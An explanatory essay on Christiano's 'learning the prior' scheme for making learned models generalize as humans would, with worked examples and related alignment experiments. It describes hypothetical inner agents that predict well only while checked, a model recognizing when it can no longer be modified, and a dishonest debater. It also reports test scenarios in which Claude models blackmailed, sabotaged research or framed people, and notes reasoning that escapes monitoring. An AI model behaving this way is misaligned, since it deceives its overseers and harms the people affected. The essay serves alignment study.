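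The other reason is that a learner with a poor prior may come to contain a better one. Christiano imagines a programming language in which every character has to appear ten times. Suppose a good explanation of some data takes 2,000 characters in a better language, and an interpreter for that language normally takes 300. In the repetitive language, the explanation takes 20,000 characters and the interpreter takes 3,000. Writing the interpreter, followed by the explanation in the better language, therefore takes only 5,000. A learner that is biased toward short programs will select this second version, and the better language will then largely determine how the learner generalizes.

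Christiano expects something similar with more capable learners. A program that reasons about what the world is probably like should predict better than a random program, so the best predictor may contain an agent that is trying to predict well. Many different goals would give such an agent a motive to predict well while people are checking, and it might stop once people can no longer check. To prevent this, he proposes giving the original learner a prior so good that nothing inside it can do better.

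The step from a better prior to an agent with its own goals is speculative, and Christiano considers it unclear how serious either problem is in practice. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a doubt about the most theoretical version, in which a learner considers every possible program. If that learner reasoned correctly and still took seriously the possibility that someone was simulating it and interfering, perhaps it would not be mistaken, and people should take the possibility seriously too. The essay's author later came to agree partly with Christiano.

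### Learning the prior, step by step

Suppose the training data, D, are forecasting questions from the past few years with their outcomes, and the new cases, D\*, are questions about the coming years. If D is small, a person can study it and make the forecasts. If there are too many new questions, the person can answer a random sample, and a network trained to imitate those answers can answer the rest. But if D has billions of examples, nobody can study it. Christiano proposes compressing its lessons into a text, z, that a person can use. This text might contain a few methods for extrapolating trends, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities.

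Beth Barnes, who worked on the scheme with him at OpenAI, calls it *imitative generalization*. It has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible different texts are before seeing any data, and a network learns to predict their judgments. People can compare two texts more easily than they can give one a probability, so in practice they would make comparisons.
2. People take a text as true and judge how probable a given label is for a single example. A second network learns to predict these judgments.
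3. An algorithm searches for the text with the highest score. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, so that the two networks don't have to guess about texts unlike any they have seen.
4. People use the winning text to label a random sample of the new cases. A final network learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The score is

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

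where the sum runs over every example x in D and its label y. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with texts instead of programs and people's judgments supplying both the prior and the likelihood. Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time. The text can also express uncertainty, for instance by stating that each infected person infects between two and three others.

### Huskies on snow

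Barnes's example is the set of labelled photographs in which every husky is on snow. The labellers have never heard of the breed, and some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. Here are the scores of two candidate texts, using natural logarithms and invented probabilities. Suppose there are 100 photographs of huskies, and people using either text would give the right label a probability of 0.95 each time:

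| Text | People's prior | Log prior | Log likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| A husky is a picture with many white pixels in its lower half | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | −5.1 | −18.9 |

The data fit both texts equally well, so the choice depends on people's prior, which favours the wolf text by a factor of 10,000. Clear evidence can still outweigh this prior. If the data included poodles on snow labelled as huskies, and each favoured the white-pixel text by 19 to 1, four would be enough to reverse the result.

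In the last step, a person sees a husky on grass, reads the wolf text and decides the dog is probably a husky. The final network learns from many such labels, so it never has to extrapolate from snow to grass. Its own bias still affects how it classifies the unlabelled photographs, but these come from the same collection as the labelled ones.

Even then, the network can fail in ways too rare to appear in the sample. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Daniel Kokotajlo considered a model that learns from N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer to each question. It has about a 90% chance of finishing training without a catastrophe and a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees only good average performance and that rare failures need other methods. *Notes on Learning the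 Prior* adds that real data don't come from one fixed collection. For example, the date changes, and a model might learn to recognize when people can no longer modify it.

The scheme also requires a sample of the new cases, so it wouldn't find situations that the designer hadn't imagined. A designer who already had CoinRun levels with the coin in other places could train the agent on them. Learning the prior is meant for tasks where people can't label the new cases without first learning from more data than they have time to read.

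### Why not just reward plausible explanations?

A simpler scheme would train one model to make predictions and explain them, rewarding correct predictions and penalizing suspicious explanations. But the explanations may have nothing to do with how the model makes its predictions.

Suppose that in past battles 50 soldiers beat 5, and 150 beat 15. A model could learn the rule that a side wins if it has exactly ten times as many soldiers, but explain its predictions by saying that the larger army wins. The predictions are correct and the explanation is sensible, so the model earns full reward. But it has to guess when asked about 50 soldiers against 10, because its actual rule doesn't cover this case.

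In Christiano's scheme, people use the text themselves. If it states that the larger army wins, they predict that the 50 will win, and the final network learns to give that answer. If it states the rule about ten times as many soldiers, they find the rule implausible and the text's score falls. The difference resembles the one between deploying a readable program and deploying a network with a program attached as its explanation.

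### Can a text hold what a network knows?

Barnes doubts that labellers could learn to recognize dog breeds from a written description as easily as from examples, because people recognize dogs partly through visual judgments they can't put into words. Diagrams might help with dogs, but it is less clear what would help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold.

Vague descriptions can also lose to precise proxies. Suppose "resembles a wolf" leaves people less certain than the white-pixel rule does, so they give the right label a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.95. The white-pixel text then gains about 0.054 points on each husky photograph. The wolf text starts 9.2 points ahead because of its prior, but falls behind after 171 photographs. The prior stays fixed while the likelihood gap grows with every example, so with a large dataset people's sense of plausibility decides the outcome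 only if the intended rule can be written almost as precisely as its rivals.

Searching for the text is also difficult because small changes to a sentence can make it meaningless, whereas training can improve a network's weights through small adjustments. Christiano and Barnes suggested having people propose and revise hypotheses, then training a model to imitate them and guide the search. This has become less of a problem since 2020 because language models can now propose and revise written rules, as in the models of number concepts and list functions. But those rules were usually a sentence long, and a text that matched a large network's knowledge might fill a library.

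As an alternative, Barnes suggests making z a neural network with written labels on its parts. For example, neuron 327 might be labeled as a detector of dog ears. People wouldn't need to know how the network detects an ear, only that it does, so the text could be much shorter. But a false label could fit the training data as well as a true one. If every husky in the training photographs is on snow, a part that detects snow could be labeled "husky".

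Barnes replies that people would judge the labels and the wiring together. If a detector labelled "husky" responds to the snow detector but not to the detectors for ears, tail and coat, they should give the combination a low prior. This works as long as the other detectors' labels are true. If the snow detector were labelled "fluffy coat", the wiring would look sensible, and people would have to test that detector on photographs of snow without dogs.

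*Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that Christiano and the researcher Geoffrey Irving came to expect that z would have to look much like the weights of an ordinary network. Much of the work would then be *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside networks.

### A thousand statements at once

To score a long text, people have to estimate the probability that everything in it is true. If it contains 1,000 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, the whole text has a probability of about 0.00004. One statement that is certainly false makes that probability zero. In a real text, many statements depend on one another, so the text's probability also depends on relationships that nobody can keep in mind at once.

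People may not need to estimate a text's absolute probability, because the search only compares texts. Barnes therefore suggests asking them whether a change makes a text more or less plausible. This is easy to judge for an isolated fact, but harder for an assumption, because changing one can affect hundreds of other statements.

Another hope is that people could judge small groups of statements and combine the results. Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger explored this in 2022, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show how it can fail. Here is a version with three statements about a single roll:

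| | Statement A | Statement B | Statement C | Any two true | All three true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Second set | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each statement has a probability of 1/2, and the probability that both statements in any pair are true is 1/4, so a judge who considers at most two statements at a time can't tell the sets apart. Yet the statements in the first set can't all be true. Considering larger groups doesn't solve the problem, because similar examples exist for any group size.

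Dividing the text into independent topics doesn't work well either. Irving describes a model that moves from a statement about huskies to one about ripe tomatoes through many small changes of wording. The first and last statements are unrelated, but there is no natural place to draw a line because neighbouring statements mean nearly the same thing.

### Judges with AI assistants

Christiano addresses the length problem by giving the judges help. In *debate*, two AI models argue about a question and a person decides who is right. In *amplification*, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants. With either method, z could contain as much text as a library. To label a photograph of a dog in a debate, the person would read only the few relevant passages that the debaters cite.

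Debate seems more promising for using a text to produce labels than for scoring its prior probability, because a label may depend on a few passages while the prior depends on all of them. A dishonest debater could show the judge the pairs in the first set of die statements and argue that the whole set had a probability of 1/4. Debate would be safe only if the honest side always had a simple reply, or if researchers understood these cases well enough to exclude such arguments.

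The assistants are also networks with their own biases. A commenter asked Christiano whether relying on them for new cases would bring back the original problem. He replied that the assistants judging a text's plausibility would have reason to inspect every part of it during training, so no part would first come into use on a new case. But by then he had become less optimistic about compressing so much knowledge into a form that people could access only through assistants.

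Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection, that people are bad at judging the plausibility of even simple claims about the world, which is why they need science. Barnes replied that science mostly supplies evidence, and people still need a prior to choose among the many theories that fit it. If assisted judges came to believe that a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. This option makes the human prior a sensible starting point, but it doesn't show that people would notice when the network's prior was better.

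### Has anyone tried it?

No published experiment appears to have tested the full scheme. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said in a podcast interview that the team had no version that seemed likely to work, although the general direction seemed right. The closest working system may be the few-shot learner with a human-fitted prior over English sentences. Its rules are short, and Python code computes what each one implies, so it avoids most of the difficulties with long texts and human readers.

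Written hypotheses can at least change how language models generalize. *On Language Models’ Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on numbers from an unknown set. After seeing 93, 43, 83 and 53, people strongly favour "numbers ending in 3" over "odd numbers", as the size principle predicts. GPT-4o didn't show this preference by default, but it did when given information about the possible hypotheses.

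### What happens when models learn from written reasons?

Anthropic has tested whether written principles affect how its Claude models behave in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional scenarios in which a model could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different texts and measured how often each copy did such things, averaged over the three kinds of scenario:

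| Training text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasoning | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice dataset was the least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed what to do. Yet it matched the result of the larger set of examples with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

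The reasons in these texts were explanations addressed to the reader, and they may not account for the whole effect. The researchers got them by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote the examples, and those instructions could have improved the answers in other ways. For the advice, Claude also rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

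Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on expectations from its earlier training, including stories about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. The team therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, few of which resembled the tests. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits persisted through further reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether they would persist under a reward that favoured a proxy.

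An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) comes closer to the coin problem. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. So a text can influence which of several values a model learns from the same examples. But the developers supplied the specification, whereas Christiano's scheme has to find a text that fits the data and people consider plausible.

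These experiments train a network on text, and its own bias determines what it learns. None of them imposes a prior over programs, or even over texts. The network can also learn the words without fully adopting the principles. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

Lindsey (2026) is more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the improvements Kutasov and colleagues measured, since they tested a limited range of situations and acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in others. Reading what a model writes may also become a less reliable way to find such behaviour because, according to Lindsey,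 Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
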